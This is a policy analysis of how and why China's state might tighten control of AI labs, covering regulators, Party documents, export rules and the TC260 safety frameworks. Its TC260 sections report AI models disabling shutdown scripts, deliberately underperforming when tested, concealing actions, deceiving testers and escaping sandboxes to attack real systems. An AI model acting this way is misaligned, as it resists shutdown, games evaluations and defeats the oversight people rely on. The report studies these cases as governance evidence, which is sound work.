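# AI safety and social stability as motives for tighter Chinese state control of AI labs

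## China's AI labs, their regulators and the forms of state control

China's most capable AI models come from about half a dozen companies, most of them private. These companies must follow rules on what their models may produce for the Chinese public, and since October 2026 they have also had to register certain AI technologies with the commerce ministry before sending them abroad. Beijing has not nationalised any of them, but it could still centralise them. Centralisation is a broader idea than nationalisation. It means that decisions about training, release or access move from several labs to the state, or to a few organisations the state picks, with or without a change of ownership.

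Growth and rivalry with the United States are the usual explanations for why China's leadership might tighten its control of AI labs, but fear is another possible motive. Officials may fear catastrophic AI accidents and misuse, information that the censors cannot reach, or a weakening of the Communist Party's hold on power. These fears are hard to tell apart because Chinese officials use one word for both safety and security and apply it to all of them.

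### The labs

Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* treats Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek as China's top AI developers in late 2026. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and Tencent are large internet groups with many other businesses. DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of Kimi) and Z.ai (Zhipu in Chinese, maker of GLM) are younger firms built around their models. MiniMax also belongs on the list, and ByteDance, which runs the video app Douyin, probably does too.

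Several of these labs publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Qwen and DeepSeek models have been especially popular. A lab cannot recall weights once it has published them, so open release matters a good deal to any argument about safety.

"Private" needs some qualification, and DeepSeek shows why. In its second funding round, which closed in the autumn, the company reportedly raised about 105.5 billion yuan (roughly $15 billion), and state capital supplied 27% of it, according to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*. The investors include China Mobile and China Telecom, two state-owned carriers. But they put their money into a partnership that gives them no votes, as Zheng (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, explains, and the founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls that partnership. It holds about 17% of DeepSeek. If the reported share is right,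 the state's part of the round comes to less than 5% of the company. (The state AI fund, a small investor in the first round, is the one outside backer with voting rights there, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*.)

The state also has its own research institutes. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 with backing from the city government and the science ministry. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* places BIGAI in what Party documents call the "new national system", in which state institutions, elite labs and firms work towards common goals, and concludes that frontier AI is a single state-directed project. That conclusion is a fair description of the planning documents but is less accurate about who runs the labs, since Liang has kept control of DeepSeek through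 two rounds of outside funding.

Besides ownership, labs can depend on the state for computing power ("compute"), which they need in enormous amounts to train frontier models. Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, according to an analyst quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced compute to companies headquartered in China. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all such access could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. A lab that lost this access would look for chips in China, where state-owned companies are among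 the big builders of computing centres.

### The regulators

China has no ministry of AI. Several bodies influence the labs, and they can be grouped roughly by whether they are mainly responsible for security or growth.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a Party and state body, writes the rules on online content, algorithms and generative AI. It was marginal to AI policy in 2017, when the science ministry led, and became the dominant regulator between 2020 and 2022, according to a history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. By then recommendation algorithms determined what hundreds of millions of people read and watched, and the CAC already policed online content. TC260, a standards committee with ties to the CAC, turns the CAC's broad rules into technical requirements that developers can follow.

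The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's civilian intelligence service. Its domestic responsibilities include "political security", the official term for protecting Party rule, the political system and its ideology. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the MSS minister, Chen Yixin, discussed AI in a long essay on national security in the Party journal *Qiushi*.

Two agencies favor growth: the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which wants large models in factories. The NDRC's influence showed in the 2023 rule on generative AI. In April the CAC proposed that developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which nobody could do. Scholars published objections and companies lobbied. The July version was milder, and the NDRC signed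 it second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. The Carnegie Endowment treats the NDRC's place as meaningful because the order of signatures on a Chinese regulation is a rough measure of bureaucratic influence.

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) regulates exports. On 16 October 2026, it and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the national list of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) also required anyone transferring or licensing those technologies abroad to register, effective immediately.

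The roles of security and growth bodies overlap. Alongside its 2025 plans for industrial models, MIIT ordered new ethics rules and tools to detect synthetic media. In November 2026 the NDRC, the growth planner, announced faster work on safety standards for AI developers.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security, which engineers writing in English usually separate. In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026) borrows definitions in which safety is about the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security is about the harm its surroundings may do to the system. A self-driving car that misjudges a pedestrian has a safety problem. A car that a hacker can steer has a security problem, which may then become a safety problem. Zhao's example from government is the British AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute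 in 2025 to reflect a change of mission. The ordinary Chinese translation of both names is the same.

The word 安全 can mean either "safe" or "secure", and this ambiguity carries into policy. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a Xinhua report by Xie and Huang (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson gave 确保人工智能技术安全可控 as the first reason for the export proposal. Translated as "ensure that AI technology is safe and controllable", this sounds like a promise that AI will not injure people or escape human control. Translated as "secure and controllable", it sounds like keeping a strategic technology away from enemies. The spokesperson went on to mention malicious code that could hit critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and the danger of hostile groups obtaining it, and ended with the aim of keeping AI under human control. These remarks support both readings, and the drafters probably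 saw no need to choose.

*Anquan* also has a political meaning. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals are central to how the state understands safe AI, so that a model could be "unsafe" for giving a politically unwelcome answer. This is much broader than the usual English sense of "safety", but it fits normal Chinese usage, in which political security is *zhengzhi anquan*.

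The word is also common in Chinese AI policy. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) maps the links between terms in American, European and Chinese AI policy texts. In its Chinese table, *anquan*, translated as "safety", is the best-connected term, ahead of "artificial intelligence", which appears nearly twice as often. Counting the word therefore shows how much officials care about *anquan* but very little about which kind they mean.

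### Five forms of control

State control of AI labs can range from a list of banned topics to a change of owner. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats seizure as the extreme end of a continuum that also includes custody of models, authority over their release and rules about who may use them. This section divides Chinese state control into five forms, according to who makes which decisions.

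| Form of control | Who decides what |
|---|---|
| Rules on outputs | The state decides what content a model may produce; the lab decides how to comply, and everything else. |
| Filing or testing before release | The lab decides what to build; a regulator decides whether it has met the published conditions for launch. |
| State decisions on release, export or access | Officials decide, case by case, whether a model or technology may go out, and to whom. |
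| State stakes, Party cells and allocated compute | The lab's managers decide, while state shareholders, Party members or suppliers of compute have means to sway them. |
| Absorption | A state owner or institution decides everything, including who runs the lab. |

Rules on outputs and requirements to file or test before release are regulation, because every lab faces the same conditions and can go ahead once it meets them. Centralisation proper begins when the state decides on release, export or access, because officials can then refuse a lab that has broken no rule. Absorption, in which an existing lab passes into state hands, is the most complete form of centralisation. BIGAI is not an example of absorption, because the state helped to set it up.

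Some measures fall between a filing requirement and a state decision. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that, according to a state-media account on 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. Under the October announcement, exporters declare the technology, its use, the recipient, the destination and the expected value, but there are no criteria for approval or refusal. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the same state-media account assuring companies that they "can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual". For now, registration looks more like filing. Once the ministry adopts the list, restricted technologies will need an export licence, which will be fully a state decision where officials can withhold it, though some technologies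 will get one automatically.

State stakes, Party cells and allocated compute are the forms of control hardest to judge from outside. A shareholding without voting rights gives the state little influence. A Party cell, the organisation that Party members form inside a workplace, may be close to management or do little beyond holding meetings. Compute is probably the strongest of the three, because a lab cannot train models without chips. The Cairo Review points to language in the current five-year plan on government purchases of computing services, compute leasing, and national monitoring and dispatch of capacity. If planners come to decide which lab gets scarce capacity, they will also decide much of who trains what, even if the labs' ownership does not change.

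The forms of control in the table can overlap and need not follow a fixed order. DeepSeek already has state shareholders and is subject to rules on outputs, filing and export registration, yet its founder still runs it. Beijing can also loosen controls, as it did with the generative AI rule in 2023. A government need not try the milder forms first, although the Cairo Review predicts that Beijing will steer its labs rather than seize them because it has so many other means of control.

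### Three motives, and how to recognise them

The catastrophic-risk motive is the fear that AI will cause very large harm through biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, or loss of control, in which systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. The uncontrolled-information motive is the fear that models will give the public facts, opinions or fabrications that the authorities cannot filter. The regime-security motive is the fear that unrest, foreign influence or companies that have grown too powerful to control will threaten Party rule.

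Fear of uncontrolled information and fear for the regime overlap, since the Party censors largely to stay in power, but they lead to different measures. Fear of uncontrolled information concerns what Chinese users see, so a government with only that motive could leave a lab's ownership and foreign customers alone. Fear for the regime also concerns who controls the lab, so it could lead to controls on a company even if its models' outputs are acceptable. Concern about catastrophic risk should lead to tests for dangerous capabilities, limits on open weights, and oversight of models that a lab uses only internally.

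Evidence that can link a motive to a control includes the stated reason and the body that acted. The stated reason is weak evidence when it is just *anquan* (safety or security), and stronger when officials name a particular danger, as the commerce ministry did with malicious code. A rule from the Cyberspace Administration of China suggests worries about content, but the safety standards from the National Development and Reform Commission show why the issuing body is not enough evidence by itself.

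Timing can help identify the motive for a control that closely follows an incident or a change in what models can do. It can also mislead, because labs sometimes act without state pressure. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations of vulnerabilities before it released GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the October export proposal. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models after the proposal, which suggests state influence, but they may also have acted on their own.

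The best evidence of a safety motive is a measure that fits the risk, and the export proposal fits only partly. It would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, as a government worried about misuse would do. But it would also grant automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology, even though open weights are the form of release that should worry such a government most. The controls would not cover use of a restricted model through an app or an online interface. A wish to support the industry's business abroad explains these exemptions better than fear of misuse does.

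That points to the main difficulty with all four tests, which is that something other than the three motives could explain a new control. If Beijing starts to ration compute in 2027, the American rule on overseas data centres will be enough to explain it, without any theory about safety. The Carnegie Endowment offers a more general explanation, that the leadership loosens control of technology when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. If so, a new control may reflect confidence more than fear, and the stated concern about *anquan* may have been there all along.

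The record before 2026 points to content safety more than other motives. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reviews scholarship that identifies content safety as the common concern of China's binding AI rules. Catastrophic risk from frontier models had entered policy only through non-binding documents.

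## How the Party leadership made AI safety a national security task

The most authoritative of those non-binding documents is the decision that the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted at its Third Plenum in July 2024. The Third Plenum takes place about once every five years and sets the country's domestic agenda. The decision contains some 300 reforms, due by 2029. One of them, stated in half a sentence, is to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

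A Party decision is an order to officials, so no regulator can fine DeepSeek for breaching it. Ministries first have to turn it into plans, laws and regulations. These later texts show which dangers officials had in mind and which powers they gave themselves.

### Two passages on AI in one decision

In the decision's official English text, the AI safety clause is in item 51, on public security, in the chapter on national security. Item 51 starts with emergency response and disaster relief, then covers workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biosafety and biosecurity, and ends with a single sentence on cybersecurity and AI.

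Generative AI comes up eleven items earlier, in a chapter on culture. In Item 40, on governing cyberspace, the Party promises to "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence". The preceding sentence is about managing the media and online public opinion together. The rest of the chapter covers topics such as ideological work, "core socialist values" and China's message to foreign audiences.

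So the drafters treated AI as two separate problems. Everything around the passage on generative AI concerns what people read and say, which points to the uncontrolled-information motive. The safety clause sits among hazards that injure people or knock out systems they depend on, and that is much closer to the catastrophic-risk motive. This placement is better evidence than the word *anquan* alone, because the neighbouring items narrow down what the word can mean. (They don't exclude politics altogether. A food scandal can become a political problem too.)

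The neighbouring items also suggest what kind of control the drafters intended. For workplaces, the decision promises better ways to find hazards and to establish liability afterwards. It promises a clearer system of responsibility for food and drugs, and monitoring and early warning for biological risks. The state can do all of this while factories and drug makers remain privately owned. If AI safety follows the same pattern, the state will probably inspect the labs without taking ownership of them.

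There are reasons not to give the layout too much weight. The safety clause names no type of AI and no particular harm. Generative AI, which DeepSeek and Moonshot make, appears by name only in the chapter on culture, so an official could read the decision as leaving the frontier labs mainly to the content regulators. The drafters were also thinking about domestic unrest in the same chapter as the safety clause, since item 52, which comes right after it, covers community-level governance, public complaints and law and order.

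The English wording can also mislead. In the sentence on cybersecurity and AI, the official translators rendered *anquan* first as "security" and then as "safety". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a Beijing social enterprise's review of the previous year, notes that some earlier official translations had used "security" for AI. Zhang and Li (2025), two economists at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, returned to "security" for the same Chinese phrase in *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*. The official translators probably chose "safety" for foreign readers, but the officials who have to carry out the clause read it in Chinese.

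Outside analysts mostly took the clause seriously. Bit Wise, in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, quotes Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, who saw it as the clearest sign so far that worries about AI safety had reached the top leaders and that they meant to act. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) more cautiously called the clause potentially significant and said that major questions remained about what exactly China was worried about. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) traces the idea to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal that China made in October 2023, and asks what such a system would look like in practice, which the decision doesn't explain.

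AI was also a minor theme of the decision. Bit Wise counts four mentions. Two concern safety or online content, and the other two concern growth, listing AI once among strategic industries and once among areas for international cooperation. The Party also promises to support "capable private enterprises" in leading national technology projects and to give private companies more access to state research facilities. These promises would be odd if the Party were planning to take over the most capable private labs.

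### What the study materials add

After a plenum, the Party publishes books to explain the decision to its members. Two are relevant here, and one has more authority than the other.

Xi Jinping and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, co-edited the first volume. According to Ng (2024), *AI Policy in China*, a talk by a Concordia AI staff member, the volume's discussion of the safety clause stresses "forward-looking prevention" and keeping risks as small as possible. It also refers favourably to the European Union's AI legislation, the international AI safety summits and some American AI safety standards. Concordia AI reports that a Party study guide, apparently the same volume, similarly says development must not compromise safety.

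The foreign examples are the most revealing part because they suggest a concern with more than censorship. A Party official who worried only about censorship would find little to admire in European AI law, and the safety summits gave a lot of attention to dangerous capabilities in frontier models. Xi's name on the volume means that an explanation of AI safety that draws heavily on foreign examples passed review at the top, though he may not have written the passage or even read it closely. The examples also involve regulation rather than state ownership, since the European Union writes rules for AI companies and owns none of the leading ones.

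The second book is a set of questions and answers. According to *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, a translation of excerpts by the American think tank CSIS, teams at two Party publishing houses compiled it, one under the Propaganda Department and the other under the Organization Department. The subjects CSIS lists for its excerpts range from industrial upgrading and military reform to social stability and demographic change, but they do not include AI safety. The remarks about prevention and European law come from the volume that Xi co-edited, not from the "100 Questions".

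Chinese scholars outside the safety community saw a different purpose in the clause. Zhang and Li argue that AI's risks make an oversight system unavoidable, and that the system would also remove institutional obstacles and release new sources of growth. They want "responsible" regulation in which the government leads and markets and communities also take part. On this view, safety oversight is partly industrial policy, because companies invest more when they know the rules. People who are not especially afraid of AI may therefore contribute a good deal to building such a system.

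### The internet regulator's interpretation

Zhuang Rongwen, the director of the CAC, was one of the first senior officials to explain what the decision meant in practice, in an interview with the state news agency Xinhua on 12 August 2024, less than a month after the plenum. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he began with growth, saying that China would strengthen its home-grown large models and computing power and guide the use of AI in different industries. On safety, he said the state would hold to certain "bottom lines" by developing standards for safety testing and emergency response, and would prevent misuse such as leaks of personal information, fake information and violations of intellectual property.

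These are everyday harms. Zhuang's examples include no biological weapons and no AI that escapes human control, although the clause he was interpreting stands next to biosecurity in the decision. He described the dangers that his agency already dealt with, which is what one would expect from the head of an agency with an existing remit. The examples tell us more about the CAC than about the Central Committee. (Within a month the standards committee TC260 published a safety framework that did include weapons misuse and loss of control, so the wider concern existed inside the same system.)

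His choice of testing standards and emergency procedures matters more for the labs, because these tools leave companies free to decide what they build. Nothing in the interview summary suggests that the CAC wanted to choose which labs could train large models.

### Emergency planning and Xi's Politburo session

In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and one of the Party's seven top leaders, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI needs safety measures as a car needs brakes. He called disorderly competition over AI a "grey rhino", meaning a probable event with a large impact, and cited the United Nations' handling of nuclear security and biosafety as a model.

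Around the same time, AI safety entered the state's disaster planning. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), which covers January to March of that year, discusses the inclusion of AI safety in public-safety and emergency plans, including the new national emergency plan. This inclusion follows directly from item 51, which begins with emergency response and ends with AI. Emergency plans mostly set out who responds after something has gone wrong, and in what order. They help prepare for an AI accident, but they give officials no say over which models a lab trains when there is no emergency.

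Xi took up the subject himself in April 2025, at a "collective study session" of the Politburo. At these sessions an outside expert briefs the leadership on a topic, and the choice of topics is a fair guide to what the leadership considers important. There had been none on AI since 2018. Most of this one was about catching up. According to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, a translation of the state media summary by CSET, a Georgetown University centre, Xi emphasised Chinese superiority in AI, better domestic chips and software, and the use of AI in scientific research. The headline put self-reliance and applications ahead of "orderly development".

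But he also called for new AI laws and regulations, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. The newsletter AI Safety in China considers this one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document, and far more specific than the plenum's half-sentence. It also reports that the government had never before used the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" about AI.

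Item 51 prescribes monitoring and early warning for biological risks, so Xi seems to have been extending an existing way of managing public hazards to AI. This could be quite demanding for the labs, because a government that wants early warning about a dangerous model has to know about it before the public does, which requires either tests before release or some knowledge of the lab's work. Xi did not say which agency would do the monitoring or what the labs would have to show it.

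Experts disagree about what to stress in the session. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees possible influence from the people behind CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, some of whom appear truly worried about catastrophic risk. If so, concern about catastrophic risk had reached Xi through scientists. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, puts more emphasis on the growth agenda. On this account, Beijing thinks it can win the competition with the United States by using AI widely, so it has improved access to computing power and data across the country instead of concentrating key resources on a few champions in a race to artificial general intelligence. The two readings are compatible, but the second counts against centralisation, because a state that wants AI everywhere has less reason to gather its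 best labs into one project.

### The Cybersecurity Law and the Five-Year Plan

On 28 October 2025 China amended its 2017 Cybersecurity Law for the first time and added an article on AI. This is the only binding law in the sequence. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, under the new Article 20 the government will support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight.

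Article 20 sets out what the state intends but gives labs no specific standard to meet. It mainly gives ministries a legal basis for later rules, and it covers support for the industry as well as oversight. This is still stronger than a Party decision, because an agency that wants to require safety evaluations can now cite a statute as well as a political instruction.

The 15th Five-Year Plan covers 2026 to 2030. The Party published its proposals for the plan in October 2025, and the government presented the plan in 2026 at the "Two Sessions", the yearly meetings of the legislature and its advisory body. The old division between content and safety is still visible. The Party's proposals place the management of online content under "core socialist values", and the next item repeats the plenum's idea of managing news and online opinion as one system. Content policy also had its own Politburo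 study session. On 28 November, a month after the proposals and seven months after the session on AI, Xi presided over a session on the long-term governance of cyberspace, according to CSIS.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) finds that the plan mostly continues existing AI policy. Its centrepiece for AI is the "AI+" initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy. The government's annual work report, which appeared alongside the plan, included explicit language on AI governance that earlier reports had lacked, and Concordia AI took this as a possible sign of more regulation during 2026. Five-year plans direct money and official attention, and this one confirms that AI safety is on the agenda, though as a much lower priority than AI adoption.

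### Xi on human control, and the foreign ministry on fear

Xi made his strongest public statement on the subject in July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He said AI should "always remain under human control", according to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him as saying that China and others must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

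Premier Li Qiang had already called human control a red line at Davos in January 2024, and he said much the same at the Shanghai conference in 2025, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports. In 2026 Xi took up the point himself, and he spoke of "loss of control" where the 2025 Politburo summary had used the vaguer "controllability". He asked for the same measures as fifteen months earlier, namely laws and regulations, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which suggests that much of the work was still to be done.

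Xi's words were partly diplomacy, since he was speaking at an international conference and called for a global governance framework in the same speech. MIRI, an American research institute, compiled its memo to show that China is willing to coordinate on AI, so it naturally chose encouraging statements. But there is some domestic evidence of the same concern. In May 2026, two months before the speech, the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and listed "operational loss of control" among the risks.

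The foreign ministry has dismissed American warnings as "fearmongering". If the ministry meant that advanced AI poses no serious danger, it would be contradicting Xi's speech and the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, who wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure.

The ministry more likely objects to who gives the warning and what might follow from it. Beijing can believe that AI may escape human control and still suspect that an American who says so wants to hold China back, for example by limiting its access to chips. The two governments also disagree about who should manage the risk. China prefers a central role for the United Nations, while an American official told the Security Council in 2025 that Washington would "totally reject" centralised international control of AI. There is a conflict of tone, and probably of interest,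 but Xi and the ministry may still agree about the technology.

China has also held official talks on AI with the United States. Xi and President Biden announced a dialogue in November 2023. Officials met in May 2024, and that November the two sides agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. The dialogue may have stalled by 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. It revived in September 2026, when Washington announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after a summit between Xi and President Trump, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The American side calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

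A government that thought the dangers were invented would have little use for an incident channel. A working channel would also give Beijing a reason to make Chinese labs report accidents, because it can't tell Washington about an accident it doesn't know about.

### A general AI law, still in preparation

A general AI law would be the obvious way to turn all this into power over labs. The government announced plans for one in June 2023, and in May 2024 the State Council's legislative plan listed it as "under preparation". Two months later an official of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, suggested going slowly, using existing rules flexibly and passing minor legislation where needed. In January 2025 the Party's annual conference on legal affairs asked for legislation to fill gaps in the rules on AI, and that April Xi asked for new laws. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign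 ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

The project was still described as "research" after more than three years, which suggests that the government had not settled the main questions by the late summer of 2026. Part of the reason may be that regulators can do a lot with existing rules, as the legislature's official said. The agencies responsible for growth may also prefer a slower pace.

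Chinese scholars have written their own drafts, which give some idea of what a law could contain. One is from a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and the other is from a group led by Zhang Linghan, a law professor who sat on a United Nations advisory body on AI. Ng reports that both include provisions relevant to frontier safety and special requirements for AI systems above a certain size. These requirements would apply directly to the frontier labs. Both drafts also contain exemptions for open-source AI, so a similar law could be strict about large models in general but lenient towards open-weight ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek, depending on how the legislature worded the exemption.

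### Powers the state has, and powers it has promised

Of these texts, only the amended Cybersecurity Law changes the law, and it does so by giving the government tasks. The plenum decision and Xi's speeches promise oversight, monitoring and early warning without specifying who may demand what from a lab. The emergency plan prepares officials for an incident, and the Five-Year Plan sets priorities. None of these texts gives an agency a standing right to stop a training run, inspect a model that a lab uses only internally, or decide which labs may work at the frontier. Of the five forms of control, the leadership has asked for more regulation but not yet for centralisation.

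The 2023 rule on generative AI already gives the state one strong power over new models. Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to give regulators access to the model, pass a safety assessment, and get approval from both the provincial and the national cyberspace authorities. The assessment is mainly about content, but Ng points out that if regulators came to fear that models could help someone build a biological weapon, they could ask developers to test for that too.

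This makes the lack of an AI law less important. Officials could probably act on the plenum's clause within months by adding tests for dangerous capabilities to a procedure that the labs already go through. The tests would apply when a model is released to the public, so they would miss models that a lab kept for its own use. To check those, the government would need a power that the leadership has so far only hinted at when it talks about monitoring.

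## Catastrophic risk in the TC260 safety frameworks

China's most detailed official account of catastrophic AI risk comes from TC260, the standards committee with ties to the CAC. TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, during the national Cybersecurity Week. Version 1.0 came out less than two months after the Third Plenum called for AI safety oversight. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. All three are voluntary, but they matter to the labs because TC260 also writes standards and has begun to turn parts of the frameworks into requirements that companies must meet.

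### How the risks changed from 2024 to 2025

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) divides AI risks into two groups. "Inherent" risks come from the technology itself, for example when a model is biased or an attacker can tamper with it. "Application" risks come from how people use AI, and range from leaked company secrets to cyberattacks. Version 2.0 added a third group, "derivative" risks, for AI's wider effects on society. These include lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards.

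Catastrophic risks make up a small part of the risks listed in the TC260 frameworks. Version 1.0 includes foreign export restrictions as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, expect political content to remain the Party's main concern among them. But TC260 rewrote the passages on catastrophic risk between the two versions, and most of the changes go in the same direction.

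Version 1.0 lists AI's escape from human control last under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changing views of work, fertility and education. It describes a future AI that might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people. Version 2.0 repeats this list but adds that the danger could follow a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence, wording quoted in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025).

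A sudden leap in dangerous abilities is harder to regulate than slow development because officials have less chance to spot warning signs and tighten the rules in response. After such a leap, the fact that a model passed its tests last year is a poor guide to its successor, which strengthens the case for checking models before anyone uses them.

In 2024 TC260 wrote that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In 2025 it also described how this might happen, noting that models learn from very broad datasets that may include basic knowledge about such weapons, and that some models can look up further documents while they answer (retrieval-augmented generation). Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the most detailed acknowledgment from the Chinese government that modern AI training takes in knowledge with military uses.

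The countermeasure hardly changed. In both versions, TC260 tells developers to keep sensitive data about these weapons out of training. That would limit what a model memorises but do little about retrieval, since a model can still retrieve documents that weren't in its training data.

TC260's view of open-weight models changed more. Version 1.0 recommends open-source release to make China's AI supply chain more secure, and the main danger it mentions is that flaws in a base model could spread to products built on it. By 2025 Chinese labs had released many strong open-weight models, and TC260 warned that these make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. They find the proposed remedy unsatisfying because it amounts to a promise to assess more thoroughly how flaws spread. Such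 assessments can't stop criminals from retraining a model they have already downloaded.

Version 2.0 also proposed grading risks on five levels, from "low" to "extremely serious", based on three factors: what people use the AI for, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. Because two of the three factors concern use, this is a sensible way to grade a hospital's diagnostic system, but it fits a frontier lab's newest model badly. Before release, such a model may have no settled purpose and only a few users inside the company, yet it could still be the most dangerous model in the country.

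TC260 added a principle of "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" to the four principles of version 1.0. An appendix puts human control first among the requirements for trustworthy AI, and TC260 suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Jiang reports that Wang called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance.

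### Loss of control in version 3.0

A year later, TC260 treated part of this risk as something that had already happened. The inherent risks in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) include models that take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive their testers, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. The framework still classes the more extreme possibility, that AI escapes human control altogether, as a derivative risk.

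The drafters support the new entry with cases from industry reports. When a user told them to shut down, some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done. Models have also broken out of test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no company, but the last case closely matches a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

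By the time version 3.0 came out, such cases had involved a leading Chinese lab as well as American ones, which gave Chinese officials another reason to take them seriously. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, at the British AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real production systems, Reuters reported.

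TC260 writes in the preface that AI has shown signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what humans can foresee and control. It calls for research into agreed rules for "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险). In version 1.0, TC260 promised timely measures against dangers to individual rights, the public interest and national security, and in version 3.0 it extended this to dangers to human survival and development.

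The same statement of principles makes promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). TC260 recommends regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try new technology and make mistakes under supervision. Like the plenum's promises to private companies, this suggests that companies will continue to run the research.

Version 3.0 is also more critical of open weights, but it doesn't favour closed models. TC260 notes that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can repair every copy after release. It also objects that the makers of closed models design their safeguards alone, under opaque rules that outsiders find hard to audit. Hugging Face's experience gives some support to this balanced view. The company said it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to analyse the July attack after more restricted American models had proved less useful. A regulator who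 believes that open models help defenders has a security reason, as well as a commercial one, to let labs keep publishing them.

HK01's *習近平出席世界AI大會* (2026) summarises Xi Jinping's speech at the Shanghai conference in July, and version 3.0 repeats the speech's passage on human control almost word for word. This gives the framework more authority inside the bureaucracy, but it also makes the text weaker evidence of what TC260's experts think, because a committee will quote Xi whether or not its members share his worries. However, the principle of preventing loss of control was already in version 2.0, ten months before the speech.

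### What a lab would have to do about a deceptive model

TC260 has described models hiding some of their abilities from testers, so its frameworks ought to be useful to a Chinese lab that finds this behaviour in its newest model.

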